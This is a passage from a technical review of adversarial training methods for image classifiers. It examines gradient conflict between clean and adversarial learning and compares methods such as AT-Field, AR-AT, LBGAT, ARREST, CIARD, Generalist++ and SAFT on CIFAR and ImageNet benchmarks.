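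Further results in the appendix to *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* are less favourable to the idea. On CIFAR-10, raising the highest coefficient from 4 to 10 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.1. Raising the lowest from 1 to 4 then lowered clean accuracy by a further 1.0 point and raised PGD-20 accuracy by 1.4. This was a slightly better trade-off, even though the change mainly strengthened the robustness term on accuracy-crucial images. On CIFAR-100, raising the highest coefficient gave the better trade-off, which is consistent with the method. The advantage of favouring one group may therefore depend on the dataset and on how strong the regularisation already is.

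*Robust Alignment* comes to a similar conclusion about weakening the attack on difficult images. It defines boundary images as those that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with a tenth of the usual budget (0.8/255). Reducing the training perturbations on these images to that level or to zero hardly changed the robustness of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy varied with the perturbation strength. Reducing the perturbations on other images severely damaged robustness. Boundary images are therefore not conflicting examples in the strict sense, since the strength of their perturbations affects only clean accuracy.

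### Conflict between pairs of images

Two images that are harmless on their own may also conflict with each other. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AT-Field* that this happens when a perturbed image and a clean image of another class have similar features. If an attack makes a dog look like a cat to the network, the perturbed dog and a clean cat have nearly the same features but need different labels. An update for one should then partly undo an update for the other.

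They describe training as a game in which each image is a player whose objective is to lower the loss of its own batch. Images in the same batch share one loss, so gradient descent can reduce it. Their Theorem 3 states that two images in different batches have opposing losses if their features are close and their labels differ. They conclude that gradient descent can then cycle without converging, and that putting the two images in the same batch solves the problem.

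The proof reasons that if the two images have nearly the same output probabilities, raising the probability of one label must lower that of the other. That is true with two classes. With more classes, both probabilities can rise at the expense of a third. The gradients of the last layer show when this matters. For two images with the same features $h$, the same probabilities $p$ and different labels $y_1$ and $y_2$, the inner product of those gradients is

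$$\|h\|^2\Big(\sum_k p_k^2-p_{y_1}-p_{y_2}\Big)$$

With three classes, the result depends on how the network divides the probability:

| $p_{y_1}$ | $p_{y_2}$ | Third class | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.81 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The first row corresponds to a perturbed dog that looks like a cat, paired with a clean cat. The gradients of these two images conflict strongly, as *AT-Field* predicts. In the last row, the network wrongly favours a third class for both images, and the gradients agree. The theorem is therefore approximately right for the case that motivates it, but not in general. The formula also covers only the last layer, and the gradients of earlier layers can differ even when the final features match.

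The argument about batches is weaker. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of two batches and $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the second batch's loss, two consecutive steps give

$$\theta-\eta g_1(\theta)-\eta g_2\big(\theta-\eta g_1(\theta)\big)\approx\theta-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_2g_1$$

With a small learning rate, this is almost the same as one step on the sum of the two losses, so the conflict exists whether or not the images share a batch. Grouping the images could still help if they would otherwise appear hundreds of steps apart, because the network changes more in that time.

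In practice, AT-Field works as follows:

1. Every 100 steps, the program computes and stores the network's normalised outputs for all clean training images.
2. It perturbs each image in the current batch with a one-step attack.
3. For each perturbed image, it finds the clean image whose stored output has the highest cosine similarity.
4. It trains on $0.9\,L_a+0.1\,L_{\text{match}}$, where $L_{\text{match}}$ is the loss on the matched clean images.

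In the paper's notation, $\lambda=0.1$ weights the matched clean loss, whereas $\lambda$ in weighted-average training weights the adversarial loss.

The matching rule doesn't require the two labels to differ, even though Theorem 3 does. If an attack fails, the closest clean image probably has the same label and may even be the same image without the perturbation. Two images with the same features, probabilities and label have identical last-layer gradients, so those gradients don't conflict. The paper doesn't report how many matches have different labels.

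The researchers added AT-Field to the one-step method TDAT and tested it with a ResNet-18 at 8/255.

| Dataset and method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TDAT | 82.25 | 55.90 | 48.33 |
| CIFAR-10, AT-Field | 83.07 | 56.73 | 48.58 |
| CIFAR-100, TDAT | 57.32 | 33.06 | 26.61 |
| CIFAR-100, AT-Field | 59.41 | 33.89 | 26.51 |

AT-Field improves clean accuracy but barely changes accuracy under AutoAttack on either dataset. The paper does not report variation between seeds, and the TDAT figures come from the original TDAT paper. AT-Field also adds 20–50% training overhead.

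Adding a clean loss could by itself explain the higher clean accuracy. When the researchers raised the weight of the matched loss from 0.1 to 0.5, clean accuracy rose to 87.84% and AutoAttack accuracy fell to 40.54%, as usually happens when training favours clean images.

The best evidence for the matching step is a control experiment. Replacing the most similar image with a random one or the least similar one lowered both clean and robust accuracy to about the level of the baseline methods. Similarity seems to matter, but the control doesn't test whether conflict is the reason. The rule may choose informative clean images more often. Restricting matches to images with the same label in one run and different labels in another would separate the two explanations.

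### Do the methods select the same images?

These methods look for related kinds of difficulty, but their criteria differ.

| Method | Images it selects | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| BAT | Atypical in ordinary training and misclassified under attack | Lower weight |
| DPLS | Often misclassified without an attack | Less certain labels |
| Ge and colleagues | Low correct-class probability under attack | Weaker robustness term |
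| *Robust Alignment* | Correct, but within a tenth of the budget of an error | Weaker perturbation |
| AT-Field | A clean image similar to each perturbed one | Extra clean loss |

Some of the selections clearly overlap. Appendix plots by Ge and colleagues show that robustness confidence correlates with GAIRAT's step count and with the quality measure of Dong, Liu and Shang. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites evidence that training images misclassified only by adversarially trained networks tend to be atypical. Lee and colleagues found that DPLS improved robustness with each of four difficulty measures, including one calculated from ordinary networks.

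But the overlap can't be complete. On CIFAR-10, atypical images make up little more than a tenth of the training set, while the accuracy-crucial group is fixed at 30%, so most accuracy-crucial images are not atypical by BAT's definition. For example, an ordinary-looking cat can be easy to recognise and still easy to attack. *Robust Alignment* excludes images that the network already misclassifies, but these are the main targets of BAT and DPLS. AT-Field selects pairs of images, and an image can conflict with one partner and agree with another. None of the papers compares its selected images one by one with those of BAT or AT-Field.

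### A direct test with per-example gradients

To test the suspicion of Xue and colleagues directly, researchers would compute a clean gradient $g_{c,i}$ and an adversarial gradient $g_{a,i}$ for every image. The inner product that determines gradient conflict in a batch of $B$ images is an average over all pairs:

$$g_c\cdot g_a=\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}g_{c,i}\cdot g_{a,j}$$

The terms with $i=j$ measure conflict within one image, and the others measure conflict between images. In a batch of 128, only 128 of the 16,384 terms have $i=j$.

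Averaging gradients over a batch can hide differences between images. Suppose a batch contains two images. Image A has a clean gradient of (1, 0) and an adversarial gradient of (2, 1), and image B has a clean gradient of (−1, 1) and an adversarial gradient of (−2, 1).

| | Adversarial gradient of A | Adversarial gradient of B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean gradient of A | 2 | −2 |
| Clean gradient of B | −1 | 3 |

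Each image's clean gradient agrees with its own adversarial gradient and conflicts with the other image's adversarial gradient. The batch-average gradients are (0, 0.5) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 1, so CA-AT would detect no conflict in this batch, although half of the clean-adversarial pairs conflict.

The table of inner products would test the claims of both CA-AT and AT-Field. If a few images cause most of the conflict, their rows or columns should contain most of the large negative values. If AT-Field is right, those values should occur mostly in pairs with similar features but different labels.

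Finding conflicting examples would also require images outside the training set. Let $\bar g_c$ and $\bar g_a$ be the average clean and adversarial gradients on held-out images. For each training image $j$, researchers would measure

$$u_j=\bar g_c\cdot g_{a,j},\qquad v_j=\bar g_a\cdot g_{a,j}$$

A small step that fits the perturbed version of image $j$ lowers the held-out clean loss if $u_j$ is positive, and it lowers the held-out adversarial loss if $v_j$ is positive. Image $j$ is a candidate conflicting example if $u_j$ and $v_j$ have opposite signs. The removal experiment of Lee and colleagues suggests that, late in training, many hard images should have a positive $u_j$ and a negative $v_j$.

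No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison. The closest is *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025), which compares each image's clean gradient with the average clean gradient of its batch and favours images where the two agree. Like the weighting method of Holtz and colleagues, it doesn't compare clean gradients with adversarial ones.

The test is feasible for a small network. Storing both gradients for 128 images takes about 11.5 gigabytes with ResNet-18, and researchers could process fewer images at a time to reduce memory use. Batch normalisation would need fixed statistics, because otherwise each image's gradient depends on the rest of the batch. The measurements should also cover several checkpoints and seeds, since noise can easily change the sign of a small inner product.

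Gradients predict only the effect of a small training step, so the last stage would be to retrain the model. Researchers would train one model without the images that showed the strongest measured conflict, and another without an equal number of images of the same classes and similar difficulty. They would then compare the models' clean accuracy and their accuracy under AutoAttack. If the two removals changed each accuracy by the same amount, measuring conflict would add nothing to the simpler measures of difficulty.

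## Separating the paths of clean and adversarial learning

When images are reweighted, both losses still affect every weight in the network. Other methods restrict each loss's effect on the network by blocking one of the paths that gradients take, training separate networks, or freezing most of the weights. Most of these papers report AutoAttack results, so their gains are easier to judge than CA-AT's.

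### The two directions of an invariance loss

Waseda and colleagues presented AR-AT, short for asymmetric representation-regularized adversarial training, at the ICLR conference in 2025. They began with a simple method that adds a third loss to the clean and adversarial ones. Let $z$ be the output of a late hidden layer for a clean image and $z'$ the output for its perturbed version. Leaving out the coefficients on the first two terms, training minimises

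$$L_a+L_c+\omega\,D(z',z)$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\omega$ sets its weight. The last term, the invariance loss, is small when an attack barely changes what the later layers receive.

Training can reduce the distance by moving $z'$ towards $z$ or by moving $z$ towards $z'$, and the gradient of the distance is the sum of these two effects:

$$\nabla_\theta D(z',z)=\nabla_\theta D\big(z',\mathrm{sg}(z)\big)+\nabla_\theta D\big(\mathrm{sg}(z'),z\big)$$

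Here sg is the stop-gradient operation, which treats its input as a constant. The first term pulls the perturbed representation back towards the clean one. The second pulls the clean representation towards the perturbed one, which the attack has corrupted, and Waseda and colleagues suspected that this caused the conflict with classification. When they trained a ResNet-18 with only the second term, the invariance and classification gradients strongly opposed each other, whereas with only the first term they agreed.

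The toy classifier with weights (2, −1) shows why. Its score serves as the representation, and the distance is half the squared difference between the clean and adversarial scores. The attack lowers the score from 0.70 to −0.05, a gap of 0.75. The clean and adversarial classification gradients add up to (−0.29, −0.38). The last two columns give the result of one step along each invariance gradient with a learning rate of 0.5.

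| Direction | Gradient | Cosine with classification | New clean score | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (0.19, −0.19) | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Perturbed towards clean | (−0.19, −0.41) | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Clean towards perturbed | (0.38, 0.23) | −0.93 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Raising the perturbed score has almost the same effect as the classification loss, while lowering the clean score counteracts it. The two directions mostly cancel when combined, and the small remainder closes the gap between the scores fastest. A stop-gradient on $z$ keeps only the update that raises the perturbed score. This increases the agreement between the gradients almost by construction, but it also weakens the pressure towards invariance.

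### The predictor and separate normalisation

AR-AT adds two more parts. The first is a predictor, a small two-layer network used only during training, which is trained to output $z$ from $z'$. The perturbed representation changes with every new attack, and the predictor is meant to absorb some of that variation before it affects the classifier's weights. With the predictor, the gradients were smaller and the representations changed less from one epoch to the next.

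The second part of AR-AT keeps the batch normalisation statistics of clean and perturbed images separate. During training, clean images have their own normalisation layers, while both groups share all the other weights. At test time, every image goes through the layers for perturbed images, because the classifier can't identify which images an attacker has altered.

These layers hold less than 0.1% of the trainable weights in ResNet-18, but they have a large effect on accuracy. When Waseda and colleagues tested an AR-AT network with the clean layers instead, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, and accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.13% to 1.98%.

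### Less conflict without more robustness

The next table shows results for the stop-gradient and separate normalisation, alone and together, without the predictor. Each cell gives clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy and the average cosine between the classification and invariance gradients.

| Network and dataset | Neither | Stop-gradient only | Separate normalisation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
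| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.93 / 46.50 / 0.06 | 82.47 / 45.21 / 0.68 | 84.35 / 47.96 / 0.14 | 85.51 / 49.30 / 0.59 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.25 / 41.17 / 0.03 | 86.60 / 42.04 / 0.31 | 87.13 / 47.31 / 0.01 | 88.27 / 47.98 / 0.23 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60.23 / 19.66 / 0.00 | 61.55 / 20.15 / 0.58 | 62.41 / 22.45 / −0.03 | 67.04 / 22.25 / 0.40 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 61.70 / 20.72 / −0.01 | 61.82 / 19.76 / 0.38 | 62.72 / 24.32 / 0.00 | 67.87 / 24.46 / 0.22 |

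For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient alone raised the cosine from 0.06 to 0.68, but AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.3 points and clean accuracy by 0.5. Across the four rows, AutoAttack accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +0.9 points. Repeated runs of the full method varied by up to about half a point, so some of these changes may be due to chance. They are not evidence that removing the conflict makes a network more robust.

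Separate normalisation, by contrast, raised AutoAttack accuracy in all four cases, by 1.5 to 6.1 points, and left the cosine between the gradients close to zero. Most of the robustness that the simple method had lost therefore came back without the gradients becoming more aligned.

The stop-gradient helped only when normalisation was separate. It then raised clean accuracy in every case, by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100, with little effect on AutoAttack accuracy. Waseda and colleagues explain that the stop-gradient lets clean and perturbed representations diverge, which makes shared normalisation work even worse.

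Conflict may therefore lower clean accuracy, but the toy example suggests another explanation. The stop-gradient also weakens the invariance loss, which could raise clean accuracy by itself. Training with both directions and a smaller $\omega$ would test this.

The ablation undermines the assumption that a higher cosine is worth pursuing for its own sake, although it doesn't test CA-AT directly because it doesn't compare $g_c$ with $g_a$.

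Waseda and colleagues also tested whether small batches caused the conflict. With the simple method on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the two gradients had opposite signs on around half the weights at every batch size, and the share seemed to grow with larger batches. They conclude that the conflict exists across the whole data distribution. But unrelated gradients would also have opposite signs on about half the weights, so the result rules out strong agreement hidden by noise but doesn't show that the gradients oppose each other.

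The predictor contributes less. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it left AutoAttack accuracy at 49.30% and raised clean accuracy from 85.51% to either 87.23% or 86.29%, since the paper's tables give different figures.

The full version of AR-AT applies the invariance loss to several late layers. It also weights the adversarial loss by the previous epoch's clean training accuracy and the clean loss by one minus that accuracy. If the network classified 90% of clean training images correctly, the next epoch uses a weight of 0.9 for the adversarial loss and 0.1 for the clean loss. On WRN-34-10, this schedule reached 52.72% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 50.35% for the best of five fixed pairs of weights. On ResNet-18, a fixed pair did equally well.

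The same changes work on TRADES, which compares output probabilities instead of hidden representations. Adding a stop-gradient, separate normalisation and an adversarial classification loss raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 81.25% to 85.62%, while AutoAttack accuracy barely changed, from 48.54% to 48.58%. The gain in clean accuracy depended on separate normalisation. Without it, clean accuracy was only 80.90%, although AutoAttack accuracy was higher, at 49.93%.

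### Learning from a clean teacher

Two networks separate the goals more completely than a stop-gradient does. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, trained a clean teacher and a robust student side by side. Their method, LBGAT, minimises

$$\big\|S(x+\delta)-T(x)\big\|^2+L\big(T(x),y\big)$$

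where $S$ and $T$ are the student's and teacher's logits. Only the teacher learns from the labels. The student tries to match the teacher's clean scores on perturbed images, and because this matching loss also updates the teacher, the teacher moves towards scores that a robust network can reproduce. Giving the student its own label loss as well lowered its PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.55% to 55.50% and hardly changed its clean accuracy.

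The following results are for WRN-34-10 at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. The teacher was a ResNet-18.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, coefficient 1 | 88.64 | 48.11 | 62.37 | 22.24 |
| TRADES, coefficient 6 | 84.92 | 52.64 | 56.50 | 26.87 |
| LBGAT | 88.22 | 52.86 | 70.03 | 27.05 |
| LBGAT plus TRADES penalty, coefficient 6 | 81.98 | 53.14 | 60.43 | 29.34 |

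LBGAT's results are some of the best evidence that a different training arrangement can improve the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, LBGAT nearly matches the clean accuracy of the weaker TRADES setting and is slightly more robust than the stronger one. On CIFAR-100, it beats both TRADES settings on both measures. Waseda and colleagues independently reproduced the results over five reruns, measuring 88.19% clean and 52.56% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 68.17% and 26.92% on CIFAR-100.

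It is less certain that the separation causes the gain. A teacher's scores also tell the student which classes resemble each other, and softer targets can reduce overfitting. Lee and colleagues improved robustness without a second network by using difficulty-based label smoothing.

Two experiments on whether the networks need to be separate had opposite results. When Cui and colleagues made LBGAT's teacher and student share their convolutional weights and kept only the normalisation separate, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 70.03% to 64.89% on clean images and from 27.05% to 24.02% under AutoAttack. Waseda and colleagues found that sharing weights improved AR-AT, but gave worse results with the simple invariance loss or with AR-AT without separate normalisation. The stop-gradient may explain the difference, since LBGAT's matching loss sends gradients into both networks and AR-AT's does not.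 But the two methods also match different layers, and nobody seems to have added a stop-gradient to the shared version of LBGAT.

A frozen teacher blocks the same route automatically. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARREST, which fine-tunes a normally trained network on perturbed images while keeping a frozen copy of the original. ARREST penalises the distance between the fine-tuned network's representation of a perturbed image and the frozen copy's representation of the clean one.

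ARREST also measures how far each clean image's representation has moved from the frozen copy's. If the distance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, it replaces that image's attack with random noise of up to the same size. Raising $\tau$ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Like friendly adversarial training, this replay step weakens the attack on selected images, but it selects them by how much the network has forgotten. Suzuki and colleagues reported 90.24% clean and 50.20% AutoAttack accuracy for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. That is about 2 points higher than LBGAT on clean images and 2 to 3 points lower under attack.

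### Two teachers that disagree

A student can also have a clean teacher for ordinary images and a robust teacher for perturbed ones. This brings the conflict back in another form, because one student has to follow both. *CIARD* (2025) describes a method for small networks that adds a third term to the student's loss:

$$a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x),t(x)\big)+b\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x+\delta),t'(x+\delta)\big)-c\,\mathrm{Push}\big(s(x+\delta),t(x+\delta)\big)$$

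Here $s$, $t$ and $t'$ are the output probabilities of the student, the clean teacher and the robust teacher. The push term is a KL divergence over the perturbed images that the clean teacher misclassifies. It has a minus sign, so minimizing the loss pushes the student away from the clean teacher's wrong answers.

As the student improves, the attacks against it change, and the robust teacher becomes less accurate on the resulting images. CIARD therefore trains the robust teacher on the student's adversarial examples as well, starting at epoch 50 of 300.

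*CIARD* reports the following accuracies for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. RSLAD uses one robust teacher, and B-MTARD is an earlier method with two teachers.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 83.99 | 50.98 |
| B-MTARD | 88.20 | 47.44 |
| CIARD, $c=0.8$ | 89.06 | 48.48 |
| CIARD, $c=1.0$ | 88.87 | 48.88 |
| CIARD, $c=1.2$ | 88.60 | 49.25 |

CIARD improves on B-MTARD by 0.7 points on clean images and 1.4 under AutoAttack. RSLAD is still 2.1 points more robust than CIARD, but its clean accuracy is almost 5 points lower. The paper ranks methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, which puts CIARD first, but someone who cares mainly about attacks would choose RSLAD.

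Changing the push weight mostly trades clean accuracy against AutoAttack accuracy. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.2 lowers clean accuracy by 0.46 points and raises AutoAttack accuracy by 0.77. The table has no row for a weight of zero. A separate plot shows that without the push term, the clean teacher became less robust during training and the student hardly improved. But in the published algorithm the clean teacher's weights never change, so its accuracy can change only because the attacked images change. The paper doesn't measure gradients, so it offers no direct evidence that the push term reduces conflict.

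### Separate learners with merged weights

*Generalist++* keeps two copies of one network and merges them into a single classifier. Wang, Mo and colleagues train one copy on clean images and the other on perturbed ones, each with its own learning rate and weight decay. After every step, a third set of weights, the global learner, moves slightly towards a weighted average of the two copies:

$$\theta_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\,\big(\lambda\theta_a+(1-\lambda)\theta_c\big)$$

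For the first 75 of 120 epochs, the copies train independently. After that, training resets both to the global weights every five epochs, and they diverge again between resets. The global learner is used as the final classifier, which is therefore no larger than a normal network.

Merging weights is closer to merging gradients than it looks. Suppose both copies start from the same weights $\theta$ and take $k$ plain gradient steps with the same learning rate. Their weighted average is then

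$$\theta-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big[\lambda\,g_a(\theta_a^{t})+(1-\lambda)\,g_c(\theta_c^{t})\Big]$$

For $k=1$, this is exactly one step of weighted-average training. The methods differ only because each copy computes later gradients at its own weights, so any benefit must come from letting the copies' weights diverge. Wang, Mo and colleagues found some support for this in a version with three learners: overwriting the copies every epoch lowered clean accuracy, and waiting seven epochs was slightly worse than waiting five. The paper also proves a bound on the merged network's error, but the proof assumes losses that are convex in the weights.

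| Training | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 AutoAttack | WRN-32-10 clean | WRN-32-10 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.32 | 44.37 | 87.32 | 46.11 |
| Weighted average, $\lambda=0.5$ | 87.34 | 40.06 | 89.27 | 44.81 |
| AGR | 85.18 | 44.42 | 87.09 | 48.19 |
| Generalist++ | 89.09 | 46.07 | 91.03 | 52.91 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Generalist++ beat equal weighting on both measures with both networks. AGR, an earlier method, steers each update using the directions of the clean and adversarial gradients, so it is the method in these comparisons most similar to CA-AT. On ResNet-18, AGR was barely better than PGD-AT. Generalist++ had 3.9 points more clean accuracy than AGR and 1.7 points more accuracy under AutoAttack.

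Part of this lead probably comes from the running average of weights built into Generalist++. Averaging a network's weights over many training steps often improves robustness by itself. When Waseda and colleagues added it to AR-AT, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 1.3 points on ResNet-18 and 3.3 on WRN-34-10. A fair baseline would be weighted-average training with the same running average and several values of $\lambda$.

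The gains are smaller on harder datasets. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Generalist++ had 2.9 points higher clean accuracy than PGD-AT and the same AutoAttack accuracy. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255, it gained 1.5 points on clean images and 0.9 under AutoAttack, measured on 5,000 images.

### Freezing most of the weights

Sparse adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT) protects a pretrained network by limiting which weights adversarial training can change. Wang, Ding and Wang first run one epoch of adversarial training and add up the size of each weight's adversarial gradient. They then select the 5% of weights with the largest totals from the network's main matrices, freeze everything else, and fine-tune with PGD-AT. Unlike CA-AT's adapter experiments, which add new modules, SAFT changes some of the original weights.

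If clean and adversarial learning mostly needed different weights, this should preserve clean accuracy. The results for vision transformers at 8/255 show the opposite.

| Network and dataset | Full training, clean | Full training, AutoAttack | SAFT, clean | SAFT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04 | 41.16 | 82.55 | 41.61 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09 | 40.53 | 78.13 | 38.47 |
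| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00 | 35.92 | 67.37 | 33.20 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14 | 22.58 | 62.60 | 21.80 |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 58.82 | 14.92 | 54.40 | 14.34 |

SAFT has lower clean accuracy than full adversarial training in every comparison, and higher AutoAttack accuracy in only one, by less than half a point. Wang, Ding and Wang suggest that freezing weights makes the network less able to fit clean images, and acknowledge that the trade-off remains. SAFT looks better as a replacement for LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models by training small added matrices. On ViT-B and CIFAR-10, it beats LoRA by 3.0 points in both clean and AutoAttack accuracy with a third fewer trainable weights.

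The choice of weights matters. With the same budget, a random 5% of the weights gave 52.32% clean and 11.92% PGD-20 accuracy, the 5% with the largest clean gradients gave 54.33% and 25.36%, and SAFT's selection gave 82.55% and 44.41%. The clean and adversarial selections shared 31% of their weights, about six times what chance would produce. This suggests a partial separation between the two goals, though the clean gradients were probably small and noisy because the pretrained network already classified 96.26% of clean test images correctly.

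The important weights also change during training. When the researchers repeated the selection at epoch 10, only 56% of the selected weights matched the original set. A fixed set chosen at the start is therefore only a rough guide to where adversarial learning takes place.

### Gains and training cost

The next table lists CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The wide network is WRN-34-10, or WRN-32-10 for Generalist++. Waseda and colleagues ran PGD-AT, TRADES, LBGAT and AR-AT themselves and measured the time per batch on ResNet-18. The results in the other rows come from each method's own paper.

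| Training | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 AutoAttack | Wide clean | Wide AutoAttack | Time relative to PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.77 | 42.42 | 86.06 | 46.26 | 1.00 |
| TRADES | 81.25 | 48.54 | 84.33 | 51.75 | 1.51 |
| LBGAT | 85.00 | 48.85 | 88.19 | 52.56 | 1.50 |
| ARREST | 86.63 | 46.14 | 90.24 | 50.20 | not reported |
| AR-AT | 87.82 | 49.02 | 90.89 | 50.77 | 1.15 |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 86.44 | 50.28 | 90.06 | 54.03 | not reported |
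| Generalist++ | 89.09 | 46.07 | 91.03 | 52.91 | not reported |
| CIARD | 88.87 | 48.88 | not tested | not tested | not reported |

The PGD-AT baseline is weak. Compared with the PGD-AT ResNet-18 that Fakorede and colleagues trained, AR-AT gains 1.1 points under AutoAttack instead of 6.6, but it still gains 3.7 points on clean images. The main benefit of these methods is therefore higher clean accuracy at about the same robustness.

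On the wide network, AR-AT without averaging is 1 point less robust than TRADES, so some of its higher clean accuracy could come from trading away robustness. Waseda and colleagues checked this by training AR-AT with a perturbation budget of 9/255, which gave 89.83% clean accuracy and 52.60% AutoAttack accuracy. TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, trained at 5/255, had the same robustness and 87.76% clean accuracy. AR-AT's clean accuracy is therefore still 2 points higher at equal robustness, though the results come from single runs.

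AR-AT also needs little extra computation. It adds one pass over the clean images and a few small layers to PGD-AT, and needs no second network. TRADES and LBGAT took longer in measurements, partly because their attacks process the clean image again at every step. The clean output doesn't change while the weights are fixed, so computing it once could save much of that time. CIARD is harder to compare because it needs a robust teacher before training starts. Retraining a WRN-34-10 teacher raised the time per epoch from 111 to 141 seconds. Generalist++ stores three sets of weights but should need little extra computation, since only one copy trains on attacks. SAFT took as long per step as full adversarial training but reduced peak memory from 6.6 to 5.6 gigabytes.

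None of these papers tested CA-AT. A ResNet-18 trained with CA-AT at $\gamma=0.8$ had almost the same clean accuracy as AR-AT with weight averaging but was 15 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Different training recipes and CA-AT's unusual batch normalisation may account for some of that gap.
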